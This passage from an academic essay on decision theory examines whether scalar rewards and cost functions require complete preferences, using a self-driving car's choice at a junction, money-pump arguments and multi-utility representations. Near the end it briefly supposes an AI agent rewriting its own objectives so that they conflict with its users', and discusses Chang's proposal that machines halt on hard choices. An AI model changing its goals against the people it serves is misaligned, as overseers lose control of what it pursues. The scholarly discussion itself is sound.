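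Now let safety and progress each take any real value from 0 to 1. No function U can represent the designer's preferences in this case, and *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2026) gives a short proof. If U did represent them, there would be a gap between U(t, 0) and U(t, 1) at each safety level t, because the designer prefers (t, 1) to (t, 0). The gaps for different safety levels would never overlap, because the worst manoeuvre at a higher level still beats the best one at a lower level. Every gap would contain a rational number, so each safety level would have a different rational. This is impossible because there are uncountably many safety levels and only countably many rationals (one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on).

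Debreu also showed that a complete and transitive preference has a representing function exactly when there is a countable set of options such that, whenever the person prefers x to y, some member of the set is at least as good as y and no better than x. Lexicographic preferences have no such set because they would need a separate member for every safety level.

A weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic ranking if a computer stores the scores to limited precision. Suppose safety comes first in the ranking and runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and progress also runs from 0 to 10. A safety weight of 101 and a progress weight of 1 preserve the ranking, because the smallest gain in safety adds 10.1 to the sum and the largest possible gain in progress adds only 10. Finer safety steps require a larger safety weight.

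### Choosing with a function that does not represent the preferences

The proof relies on the condition that a higher number implies a better option. One can drop this condition and still use the function to choose. Such a one-way function gives x a higher number than y whenever the person strictly prefers x, but a higher number does not imply a preference. Robert Aumann, an economist and mathematician, developed this idea in 1962 for preferences over lotteries. Gorno and Monteiro call a one-way function a Richter–Peleg representation if it also gives equal numbers to options the person is indifferent between.

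Suppose a designer is sure only that more safety and more progress are good. She prefers one manoeuvre to another only if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, so A, B and C, which scores (4, 4), are all incomparable for her. Every weighted sum of the two scores with positive weights, including the plain sum, is a one-way function for these preferences, because any manoeuvre she prefers to another has a higher sum.

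Maximising a one-way function never selects an option when the person prefers another available one, since the preferred option would have a higher number. Someone who accepts only trades that raise the number also avoids money pumps, which are series of trades that leave a person with something worse than they started with. Neither result requires completeness. A one-way function also doesn't have to favour the extremes. For example, the sum of the square roots of the scores is another one-way function for the designer's preferences, and it selects C, which gets 4, while A and B each get about 3.16.

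The drawback of a one-way function is that it adds rankings to the designer's own. The plain sum puts A above C, by 10 to 8, and ties A with B, although she has no view on either pair. Nobody can recover her preferences from the numbers. Gorno and Monteiro explain that a tie may mean that she is indifferent or that the options are incomparable.

Gorno and Monteiro prove that if transitive preferences have a one-way function at all, then for any one set of options they have one whose highest-scoring options are exactly those that no available option beats. At the junction, such a function could give A, B and C the same number. But a single function cannot always do this for every set of options, as the passenger's preferences show. To allow both options when only A+ and B are available, the function must give them equal numbers, and the same is true of A and B. A+ and A would then have the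 same number, although she prefers A+. A planner that uses one cost function in thousands of situations will therefore sometimes exclude manoeuvres that the passenger's preferences permit.

Aumann also claimed a converse for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. If no other available lottery is preferred to a given lottery, then that lottery maximises the expected value of some one-way function. Gorno and Monteiro report that this claim was false as first stated, and that Aumann re-established it in 1964 under a stronger continuity condition. The error did not affect the result that maximising a one-way function avoids dominated options.

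One-way functions do not always exist. Lexicographic preferences over pairs of real numbers have none, because they are complete and have no representing function, and for complete preferences a one-way function in Gorno and Monteiro's sense is also a representing function. With a finite or countable set of options, a one-way function exists whenever the preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. The passenger's preferences meet this condition if A and B are incomparable for her. They violate it if she has Luce's intransitive indifference, because then A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A+, and A+ is better than A.

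Wang's claim that a global reward function "presupposes" completeness is thus correct if the function is meant to represent someone's preferences, but too strong if the function only has to produce acceptable choices.

### Whose preferences the argument concerns

In a system trained on a reward, the designer's preferences, the training signal and the finished system's dispositions are distinct. The proof applies to the designer's preferences if the designer offers the reward as a representation of them. Wang reports that engineers of self-driving cars don't claim this. He calls their use of a weighted sum "pragmatic, not normative", because nobody maintains that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. If that is right, the engineers are not committed to complete preferences, which weakens his own claim about what a cost function presupposes. The rankings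 added by the weighted sum still affect passengers and pedestrians, whatever the engineers intended.

The training signal is a set of numbers, so its totals have a complete order even if nobody has the corresponding preferences. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing in isolation, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences they express unchanged. Deriving preferences from rewards requires conventions about how rewards combine over time and how the totals correspond to preferences. If the convention is that a higher total always implies a better option, completeness follows. It does not follow if the reward is treated as a one-way function, where a better option always has a higher total but a higher total need not imply a better option.

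Whether a finished system has complete dispositions depends on how it makes decisions. A planner that computes a cost for every trajectory and picks the lowest has them by construction. A neural network trained on a reward may not maximise that reward, or any other function, in new situations. Wang accepts a version of this point for large language models. He concedes that his argument about optimisers may not apply directly to them because, although developers train them with scalar reward models, a model that answers a question about Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting text. Finding out whether such a model's dispositions are complete requires evidence about its behaviour.

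### The axioms behind a scalar reward

In reinforcement learning, the most precise statement of what a scalar reward requires comes from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Its authors, Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, start with preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because outcomes may be uncertain, the preferences also cover probability distributions over histories. Write P, Q and R for three such distributions. The axioms are:

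1. Completeness, for every pair of distributions.
2. Transitivity, for any three distributions.
3. Independence: P is at least as good as Q exactly when mixing P with R is at least as good as mixing Q with R in the same proportions.
4. Continuity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

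The fifth axiom can be stated without measuring strength of preference. It requires two gambles to be equally good. The first gives t followed by P with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise gives Q. The second is the same with P and Q swapped. Suppose P is worth 10, Q is worth 4, the step t brings a reward of 1, and γ(t) is 0.5. Then t followed by P is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and t followed by Q is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) is 2/3, so the first gamble is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4 = 16/3, and the second is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10 = 16/3.

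The Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r, a discount γ and a utility u such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

for every step t and history h, where u represents the preferences and the utility of a distribution is the average utility of its histories. A reward is "Markov" if it depends only on the most recent observation and action.

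The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and together they give every history a utility. One could define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility, but calculating this might require remembering the entire history. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Completeness is one of the first four axioms, so even a reward that depends on the past requires complete preferences.

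The theorem's completeness axiom requires preferences to rank all distributions over finite histories, including histories that no real environment would produce. A designer might rank every manoeuvre a car could make and still violate the axiom. Bowling and colleagues recognise that completeness is disputable. They distinguish indifference between an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on the incomparability of virtues such as justice and mercy, and note that Aumann's axioms do not require completeness.

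Even complete preferences over finite histories can leave some policies incomparable. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, its distribution over histories is always at least as good. Suppose rewards are undiscounted, one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and another earns 0, 1, −1, 1 and so on. Their running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. The lead changes at every step, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. This doesn't contradict the proof, because its first step requires each policy to have a single final total, and neither does. If the rewards are bounded and the discount is a constant below 1, the totals converge and one can compare their limits.

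### Preferences that fail for other reasons

Many preferences that a scalar reward cannot express are complete. In 2021, Abel and several colleagues found that Markov rewards cannot express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, suppose a robot should water a plant exactly once a day, either in the morning or in the evening. Those two policies are acceptable, while watering at both times and never watering are unacceptable. If the designer regards the acceptable policies as equally good and the unacceptable ones as equally bad, the designer's preferences are complete.

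If the reward depends only on the time of day and the action, each policy's total is its morning reward plus its evening reward. Between them, the two acceptable policies include watering once and not watering once in the morning, and the same in the evening. The two unacceptable policies do too, so both pairs have the same combined total. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. The preferences violate the fifth axiom because whether watering in the evening is good depends on what happened in the morning. The problem is solved if the robot's current state records whether it has already watered the plant.

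Constraints cause another kind of failure. Suppose the car must maximise expected progress, subject to an expected safety score of at least 4. C satisfies the constraint and B does not, so C is better. An equal mixture of C and A averages 7 for safety and 2 for progress, while an equal mixture of B and A averages 5 for each. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, but the second makes more progress, so the ranking reverses, which violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a similar example, along with one in which a constraint violates continuity. The rule can still be complete if it also specifies how to rank options that break the constraint.

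Lexicographic preferences violate continuity when there is risk, even if the scores have limited precision. With the safety weight of 101, a 1% chance of losing 0.1 of safety lowers the expected reward by 0.101, so the planner would accept that risk to gain 1 unit of progress, but a designer who puts expected safety strictly first would refuse it.

Abel and Ho conclude that the range of goals a reward formalism can express is a different property from how easy it is to compute with. Markov rewards are popular largely because they suit dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation that the Bellman equation makes possible. Their popularity is therefore poor evidence that designers have complete preferences.

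### The exchange over "Reward is enough"

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that learning with several objectives is a special case, which a general method for maximising a scalar reward would also solve. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and eleven colleagues replied that weighted sums miss some good trade-offs, that no scalar can represent lexicographic preferences, and that a system which observes only a total cannot readily adapt when priorities change.

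The objection about missed trade-offs applies more to weighted sums than to scalar functions in general, since maximizing the sum of square roots selects C. It still partly applies to standard reinforcement learning, because a nonlinear function of an agent's total scores may not break down into a reward for each step. The lexicographic objection is correct for continuous scores and for risky choices, but if the outcomes are certain and the scores have limited precision, a large enough weight on the higher-priority score reproduces the lexicographic ordering.

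The objection about changing priorities is the most useful in practice. Silver and colleagues mention a kitchen robot that might maximise its user's healthy eating or positive feedback. If the robot observes only a combined total, it has no record of how each action affected each objective. A robot that observes each score separately can learn policies for several possible trade-offs in advance and switch between them when the user's priorities change.

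Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that a single reward signal could not combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. The difference in urgency alone doesn't show this, because the reward for eating could rise as the animal gets hungrier.

Neither side defends incomplete preferences. They disagree about whether a learning system should receive the separate scores. Vamplew and colleagues assume that an agent with several objectives wants to maximise "some measure of *utility*" that captures the desired trade-offs. If that measure is a real number, it ranks every pair of outcomes, and their lexicographic example is also complete. One could therefore agree with them and still accept completeness.

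### Telling incomparability from indifference

Wang also argues that even an optimiser that makes acceptable choices cannot recognise which of them involve incomparable options. He calls this the Identification Problem. A scalar function gives two options either different numbers, which look like a preference, or the same number, which looks like indifference.

He thinks Pareto optimisation does not solve the problem, because it returns every Pareto-optimal option even though a person may be indifferent between two of them, find them incomparable or clearly prefer one.

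He is right about both outputs, but for different reasons. The scalar function discards information about the preferences, as Gorno and Monteiro's results confirm, while the Pareto comparison never receives it, because it uses only the scores on each objective. The Pareto comparison passes the small-improvement test at the junction, since neither A nor A+ beats B on both objectives, but it leaves far too many pairs unranked, including pairs that almost anybody would find easy to rank. No algorithm that receives only the scores could do better, because two people can have different preferences over the same scores.

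Wang also considers whether a system could use its own randomness as a warning that two options are incomparable. A policy that chooses two options with nearly equal probability has high entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. He objects that equality and uncertainty also produce even probabilities. Repeating the measurement after a small improvement to one option doesn't help. Under a common rule that makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the totals, A and B each have a probability of 50 per cent. Replacing A with A+ raises that option's probability to about 56 per cent, whether the passenger was indifferent between A and B or found them incomparable.

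His claim is too strong if it covers every system that contains a scalar function. A planner could calculate the equal-weight total but rank one manoeuvre above another only if the first is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, or if its total is more than 1 point higher. It would report any other pair as incomparable, unless their scores were identical. Like the passenger, this planner would rank A+ above A but leave both unranked against B. It would also rank a manoeuvre at (9.99, 10) well above A.

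The cautious planner would still wrongly label A and B incomparable if another passenger were indifferent between them. Someone also has to choose the margin of 1 point, and the right margin depends on the passenger's preferences. Wang proposes using an ensemble of reward functions with different weights, which must agree before the system ranks two options. This approach needs similar information.

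How much it matters to identify incomparable options depends on the decision. Wang accepts that people have long relied on computer programs that cannot do this, and that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. Policy decisions allow more time. He describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Each rule gave a definite ranking whenever a liver became available, but the researchers reported total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance separately, and left the choice between the rules to policymakers.

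## Whether rational preferences must be complete

If rationality required complete preferences, a designer who assumed them would only be assuming that the people a system serves are rational. The designer would still have to learn each person's ranking, and real people's preferences might be incomplete, but the assumption would not be wrong in principle.

No theorem proves that rational preferences must be complete. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" for the claim that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found none that implies this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes completeness as an axiom and is not about dominated strategies.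 The Complete Class Theorem is about them, but it also assumes completeness. The case for requiring completeness therefore depends on money-pump arguments.

### Trading down through an incomparable option

Suppose the passenger can book a manoeuvre for the next junction and change the booking later. She has booked A+, the slightly safer version of A. A trader offers to swap it for B, and tells her that he will then offer to swap B for A. She has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, so she may accept both offers. If she does, she ends up with A, although she prefers A+ and could have kept it.

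Thornley credits this example to Ruth Chang. The most careful treatment is by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Slightly simplified, the premises are:

1. The passenger prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them, and is not indifferent.
2. If she prefers neither of two options, she may rationally choose either.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still get, not on what she turned down earlier.
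4. It is irrational to end up with A if she knew that she could keep A+ for free.
5. If a series of choices is irrational, then one of the choices is irrational or the preferences behind them are.
6. If certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The first three premises imply that each swap is rational. The fourth implies that making both swaps is irrational, so by the fifth, the trader's preferences are at fault. But nothing forces her to accept either offer, so the sixth premise does not yet apply, and she might only exchange B for A+.

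Gustafsson thinks that a rational passenger would refuse the first swap. Accepting it leads to another choice, not straight to B, and that choice could leave her with A, which is worse than A+, but with nothing better than A+. He therefore adds a principle of precaution:

7. If going on could leave her with something worse than she would get by stopping, and could not get her anything better, she must stop.

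He derives it from premises 3 to 5 and the assumption that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the person does later. The two-swap pump doesn't work on a cautious passenger, so Gustafsson builds another that exploits her caution. Let A− score (9.5, 0) and B− score (0, 9.5), and suppose she has no preference between any version of A and any version of B. She starts with A+, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

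| Offer | Accepting gives her | Refusing could give her | Rational response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A− or B | Accept |
| Second | A− | B | Either |
| Third | B | B− or A+ | Accept |
| Fourth | B− | A+ | Either |

She works backwards from the last offer, where she has no preference between B− and A+ and so might take either. If she refused the third offer, she could therefore end up with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get anything she prefers to B, so she would accept. The second offer is then a choice between A− and B, and she might again take either. If she refused the first offer, she could end up with A− and could not get anything she prefers to A, so she must accept. She ends up with A, although she could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers.

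Only a passenger who looks ahead falls into this trap. A passenger who treated each offer as the last would refuse the first two, because she prefers A+ to both A and A−.

### Refusing anything worse than a rejected option

Thornley denies premise 3. He proposes a rule that the passenger never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the two-swap pump, she may exchange A+ for B, but she then refuses A. In the four-offer pump, the rule excludes A− once she has refused A, and B− once she has refused B. Refusing the first offer can now lead only to B or A+. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so a cautious passenger would refuse.

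The rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can reason backwards. Suppose it did require this after she had turned down Z and had to choose between X and Y. The rule would exclude X because X is worse than Z, so she would have to choose Y even though she prefers X to Y. By transitivity, Y is also worse than Z. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than Z, so she would not have turned Z down.

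Refusing every swap between incomparable options would also prevent the money pump, but a passenger who could exchange A for B, and then B for A+, would miss a free improvement from A to A+. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell discuss an agent of this kind, which never trades an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one or vice versa. Wentworth had once thought such an agent need not be doing anything wrong, but he and Lorell now claim that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy.

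Sami Petersen disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), with a rule that avoids both sure losses and missed gains. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given its remaining options and picks one that it did not rank below any of the others earlier. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule and reasons backwards never ends up with a dominated plan, even when the outcomes are uncertain. The preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. Petersen also shows that backward reasoning without the earlier comparisons can leave the agent worse off.

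Gustafsson replies that past options should not matter. He considers a rule similar to Thornley's, on which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. He grants that this rule would block his argument if rationality required people to follow it, but he sees no reason why it would. When the passenger chooses between B and A, she can no longer have A+, so having given it up should not affect her choice. Taking A makes her earlier swap look foolish, but he thinks taking A is not in itself a mistake.

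The sunk-cost objection is weaker here than usual. Honouring sunk costs is normally a mistake because it means choosing something one likes less, and Thornley's rule never requires that. Premise 3 also favours complete preferences. A passenger with complete and transitive preferences who finds B as good as A+ must prefer B to A, so she refuses A without needing to remember what she turned down. Only a passenger with incomplete preferences needs to remember that, and under premise 3 her memory cannot affect which choices are rational.

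Still, Thornley has not shown that breaking his rule would be irrational. If breaking it is permissible, the passenger can make two permissible choices that add up to a loss. Thornley can accept this because he is arguing against the prediction that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and a system that follows the rule loses nothing by its own standards. So the money pump does not show that incomplete preferences lead to losses, and it needs premise 3 to show that they are irrational.

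Other replies deny other premises. One could reject premise 5 and say that the two swaps are irrational together, although neither the individual swaps nor her preferences are irrational. Gustafsson answers that she would then do nothing wrong at any moment, so a requirement against making both swaps could never guide her. One could also say that she cares about being exploited, so "A after giving up A+" is worse for her than A alone. This denies that she has the preferences in premise 1 over the outcomes she actually faces. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about exploitation for its own sake. An engineer might reject premise 6, arguing that preferences may be good enough if they would cause trouble only in an unlikely situation. Gustafsson does not claim that his money pumps are likely to occur.

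### Whether the rule makes preferences complete after all

Once the passenger has exchanged A+ for B, she reliably refuses A, just as if she preferred B. If this kept happening, her behaviour might become indistinguishable from the behaviour of someone with complete preferences. In reply, Petersen distinguishes what an agent chooses from what it was permitted to choose. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards one of them. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but at the start it could have gone either way.

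This reply assumes that the agent knows what it may face later. For agents that don't, Petersen proves that no completion occurs unless new options appear, and that if they do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits the completion. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal just moves all the completion to the first step. The objection is fair for a single sequence of choices, because the plan picked at the start settles the later ones. But no single function matches the agent's permitted choices across different sequences, because it would have to score A and A+ equally.

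### Aumann's doubt

In his 1962 paper, Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought other axioms also described real people inaccurately, but he found this one hard to accept even as a norm. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for intuition. He asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases.

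Gustafsson answers the objection that completeness demands too much of a finite mind. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so nobody needs to have ranked every pair in advance, just as a calculator does not need to store every sum. His answer does not cover someone who compares two options carefully and still cannot rank them.

Wang gives the classic example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even with good estimates of what he could contribute and how miserable she would be if he left, he found neither option better. A slightly larger contribution to the war would presumably not have made joining the better option. Philosophers offer four main explanations of such cases. All four are compatible with the result of the small-improvement test, so the test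 cannot show which is correct.

### Incomparability and parity

The simplest explanation is that the options are truly incomparable. If so, no scalar function describes the case correctly, and further research would not find one. Wang takes this view, though he leaves open whether vagueness could explain some cases. He thinks tossing a coin is entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often seems unfitting for a choice like the student's.

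Chang thinks that the options do compare, by a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Her best-known argument, from 2002, starts from the claim that Mozart was more creative than some talentless sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, ending with Michelangelo. Chang claims that such a slight difference cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. But neither seems more creative than the other, and the small-improvement test suggests that they are not equal either, so some fourth relation must hold between them. The claim about slight differences is doubtful, because similar reasoning, starting with a bald man and adding one hair at a time, would prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

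If parity exists, a scalar function misdescribes it too. Parity differs from incomparability in what the agent should do next. According to Wang, Chang holds that arbitrarily picking between options on a par is never intrinsically permissible. On this view, a planner that picked randomly between such options would be making a mistake, even if it had correctly left them unranked.

### Vagueness and ignorance

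John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague, like "bald". Suppose A's safety score rises gradually while B stays the same. A is clearly worse than B at (1, 0) and clearly better at (40, 0), but for a range in between, "A is better than B" is neither true nor false. On a common theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. If every precise meaning of "better" ranks A and B or makes them equal, it is true that one of them is at least as good as the other, even though this may not be true of either in particular.

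Completeness therefore still holds, and each precise ranking may have its own scalar function. A designer who picks one of these functions gets the structure right but adds precision that the facts lack. The designer would misdescribe the case by presenting that function as the only correct one, and more data would not single one out.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for true incomparability. Near the blurred upper edge of the middle range, it is false that B is better than A, but unclear whether A is better than B. Broome holds that this asymmetry is enough to make A better, so this cannot be unclear. A range of incomparable options would therefore need sharp edges, which it does not seem to have. A defender of incomparability can reply that A need not be better just because it is false that B is.

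The distinction also matters for money pumps. Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete, but succeeds if they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate.

The last explanation is ignorance: one option is better, or they are exactly equal, but the student does not know which. If he is very unsure how the options compare, he still would not know after a small improvement to one of them. On this account a scalar function can describe the case correctly but is hard to find. Wang objects that the student's choice would remain hard even if he could predict the consequences of both options exactly. This rules out ignorance of the consequences, but not ignorance of how much each consequence matters. The student could know precisely how lonely his mother would be and still not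 know how to weigh her loneliness against the liberation of France.

Uncertainty can also produce preferences that really are incomplete. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that a person's preferences are indeterminate when her confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. Better evidence could settle her preferences, but until then a scalar function would describe her as more decided than she is, even if there is a fact about which option would serve her best.

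### Goodman and Chang on AI design

Bryce Goodman argued in 2021 that hard choices set a "hard limit" on building AI that makes decisions. In a 2024 essay, Chang agreed that current technology does not accommodate them. She allowed that some sophisticated designs can handle uncertainty, incompleteness and indeterminacy, but regarded hard choices as a distinct phenomenon. She argued that if machines are to share human values and choose on people's behalf, they should face hard choices too, and should stop and wait for human input when they do.

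Wang agrees that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices but thinks that Goodman and Chang argue for this badly. Chang does not say which kind of AI she means, and Goodman, who wrote before ChatGPT, discusses only supervised and reinforcement learning. Neither considers large language models, which can generate text that calls a choice hard and explains why. The criticism is reasonable, but a planner that minimises a single cost function still has no way to report that a choice is hard.

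His second objection draws on his points about self-driving cars and about ordinary software, which people accept even though it cannot identify hard choices. The objection is strong against a general rule of halting, but not against halting when there is time to wait.

Wang's third objection is that Chang defines hard choices in terms of practical reasons, and no existing machine responds to reasons. A car may reliably avoid a manoeuvre with a 50 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, but in his view this shows only that the car ranks the manoeuvre low. The objection works against the claim that machines should themselves face hard choices. It does not refute the advice to halt, because a machine could stop when its user's reasons do not settle the choice, even if it had no reasons of its own.

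Wang also complains that the two offer no constructive proposal. Chang does propose that a machine halt when it faces a hard choice, but does not explain how the machine could recognise one.

Wang and Chang agree that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option. Sartre's student, for example, might have changed his priorities and become a different sort of person. Wang argues that AI agents could not do this even if they could recognise hard choices, because no known technology lets them revise their objectives as people do. Some systems modify their own reward models, but only within a framework their designers have set. Wang is unsure whether anyone should try to remove this limit, since an agent that could rewrite its objectives to settle a hard choice might also adopt objectives that conflict with those of the people it serves.

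## Representing incomplete preferences with a set of weights

A designer can keep the weighted sum and still represent incomplete preferences by using a set of weight vectors instead of one. The set contains all the vectors that seem acceptable, and one option ranks above another only when every vector in the set ranks it higher. Economists have proved that dropping completeness from expected utility theory leads to rankings of this form.

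### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out what remains when only completeness goes. They assume that preferences over lotteries are transitive, that every lottery is at least as good as itself, and that independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity hold. It follows that there is a set of utility functions such that

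p is at least as good as q exactly when E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u) for every u in the set

where E(p, u) is the probability-weighted average of u over the outcomes of p. Economists call such a set a multi-utility representation. As Danan and colleagues point out, preferences that satisfy these axioms are complete exactly when one function is enough.

Dubra and colleagues also show that the set is unique except for details such as the scale of each function or whether the set includes averages of its other members. Anyone who knows the set can work out which options are incomparable, which is impossible with a one-way function.

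Suppose the scores at the junction are utilities, and the passenger's set contains every weighted sum with a safety weight from 0.3 to 0.7. A unit of safety is then worth between 0.43 and 2.33 units of progress.

| Manoeuvre | Scores | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| A+ | (10.5, 0) | 3.15 | 5.25 | 7.35 |
| B | (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

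Each manoeuvre's total changes linearly with the weight, so if one manoeuvre beats another at both 0.3 and 0.7, it also does so at every weight in between. B beats both A and A+ at 0.3 and loses to both at 0.7, so it is incomparable with each of them. But A+ beats A at every weight. These are the preferences that no scalar function could represent. C is incomparable with A and with B, because it beats A only at low safety weights and B only at high ones.

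A range of weights also ranks some pairs that a Pareto comparison leaves unranked. The manoeuvre at (9.99, 10) is slightly less safe than A, but its total is just under 10 throughout the range and always higher than A's. A single weight would rank every pair, while a range covering all weights from 0 to 1 would leave only the Pareto comparison.

### Sweeping over the acceptable weights

A planner that can only maximise could try each acceptable weight in turn and list the options that score highest under each. Ideally, the list would contain exactly the undominated options. An option is undominated if the passenger prefers no other available option to it.

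*Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations* (Evren, 2014) shows that this often fails under the rule of Dubra and colleagues, because a function in the set may give two options the same number even though the person prefers one of them. For example, a manoeuvre at (11.75, −0.75) ties with A at a safety weight of 0.3, where both total 3, and beats A at every higher weight. Under their rule the passenger prefers the manoeuvre, but a planner that maximises the total at 0.3 might return A. Conversely, leaving out the weights at the ends of the range can exclude undominated options that have the highest total only at those weights.

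Evren therefore uses a stricter rule. The person prefers p to q only if every function gives p a strictly higher average, and is indifferent only if every function gives both the same average. The set of functions must also be compact, so a range of weights must include its end points. Under this rule, A and the manoeuvre at (11.75, −0.75) are incomparable. Evren proves that such a set exists if preferences satisfy the usual independence conditions and two forms of continuity. The first is that a strict preference survives any small enough change to either lottery. The second is that if lotteries better than q and lotteries worse than q both come arbitrarily close to p, the person is indifferent between p and q. He concedes that an option may not count as better even if it is at least as good under every function and better under most.

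Sweeping the weights works whenever the available lotteries form a convex set, that is, when the person can also choose any random mixture of them. The undominated lotteries are then exactly those that maximise some function in the set (or some average of its functions). For example, in a continuous range of manoeuvres, a safety score of s might come with a progress score of 10 − s²/10. Sweeping the safety weight from 0.3 to 0.7 returns every manoeuvre that the passenger's incomplete preferences permit, which are those with a safety score between about 2.1 and 10. The passenger has reason to reject all the others. A planner with a fixed weight of 0.5 would return only the manoeuvre with a safety score of 5 and a progress score of 7.5.

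If the options do not form a convex set, the sweep may miss some undominated ones. Suppose the car must choose A, B or C and cannot randomise. The passenger prefers neither A nor B to C, so C is undominated, but no weight selects it. Evren shows that the sweep finds exactly the available options that would remain undominated if randomising were allowed. C would then be dominated, because a coin toss between A and B beats it at every weight.

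The economist Yuval Heller gives the example of an academic called Klaus, who has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether she prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another specialises in vegetarian dishes, and a third serves both at a lower quality. Klaus has no preference between any two of them, but choosing one of the specialists at random may be better than booking the third. Heller has proposed that a choice is rational only if no random choice of this kind is better. A designer who agrees can rely on the sweep, but one who wants to keep C on the list has to compare the options pair by pair under all the weights.

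### Coin tosses and negative dominance

Oddly, the passenger prefers the coin toss to C, even though she prefers neither of the two possible manoeuvres to C. This could not happen if her preferences were complete.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that rules out this oddity. Negative Dominance holds that if a person prefers one lottery to another, then she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. For complete preferences, this is equivalent to a principle nobody disputes, that if every outcome of one lottery is at least as good as every outcome of another, then the first lottery is at least as good as the second. Lederman proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance contradicts independence, given some otherwise plausible assumptions.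 Multi-utility representations all satisfy independence, so they violate Negative Dominance whenever the incompleteness has the same structure as at the junction.

He would give up the independence axiom. In his example, a consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges is offered a lottery over two trades, neither of which she prefers to what she already has. He argues that she will only ever take home one of the outcomes, not the lottery itself. He constructs a theory with a weaker form of the axiom and proves that the theory is consistent.

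Whether this is persuasive depends on why the preferences are incomplete. If the passenger has a true weight between 0.3 and 0.7 but does not know it, she has a good reason to prefer the toss to C, because the toss is better by her true weight, whatever it is. Klaus is in this position, since his guest has definite tastes. But if no weight is the true one, the toss's higher score at every weight is a weaker reason to prefer it, and it matters more that she will end up with A or B. Which axiom a designer should keep therefore depends partly on whether the incompleteness comes from ignorance or true incomparability.

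Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti earlier considered a less attractive axiom, under which mixing two incomparable pairs in the same proportions always gives incomparable lotteries. Suppose B+ scores (0, 10.5). A+ is incomparable with B, and B+ with A, so the axiom implies that a coin toss between A+ and B+ is incomparable with a coin toss between A and B. Lederman objects that the first toss is plainly better. Negative Dominance allows this preference because A+ is better than A.

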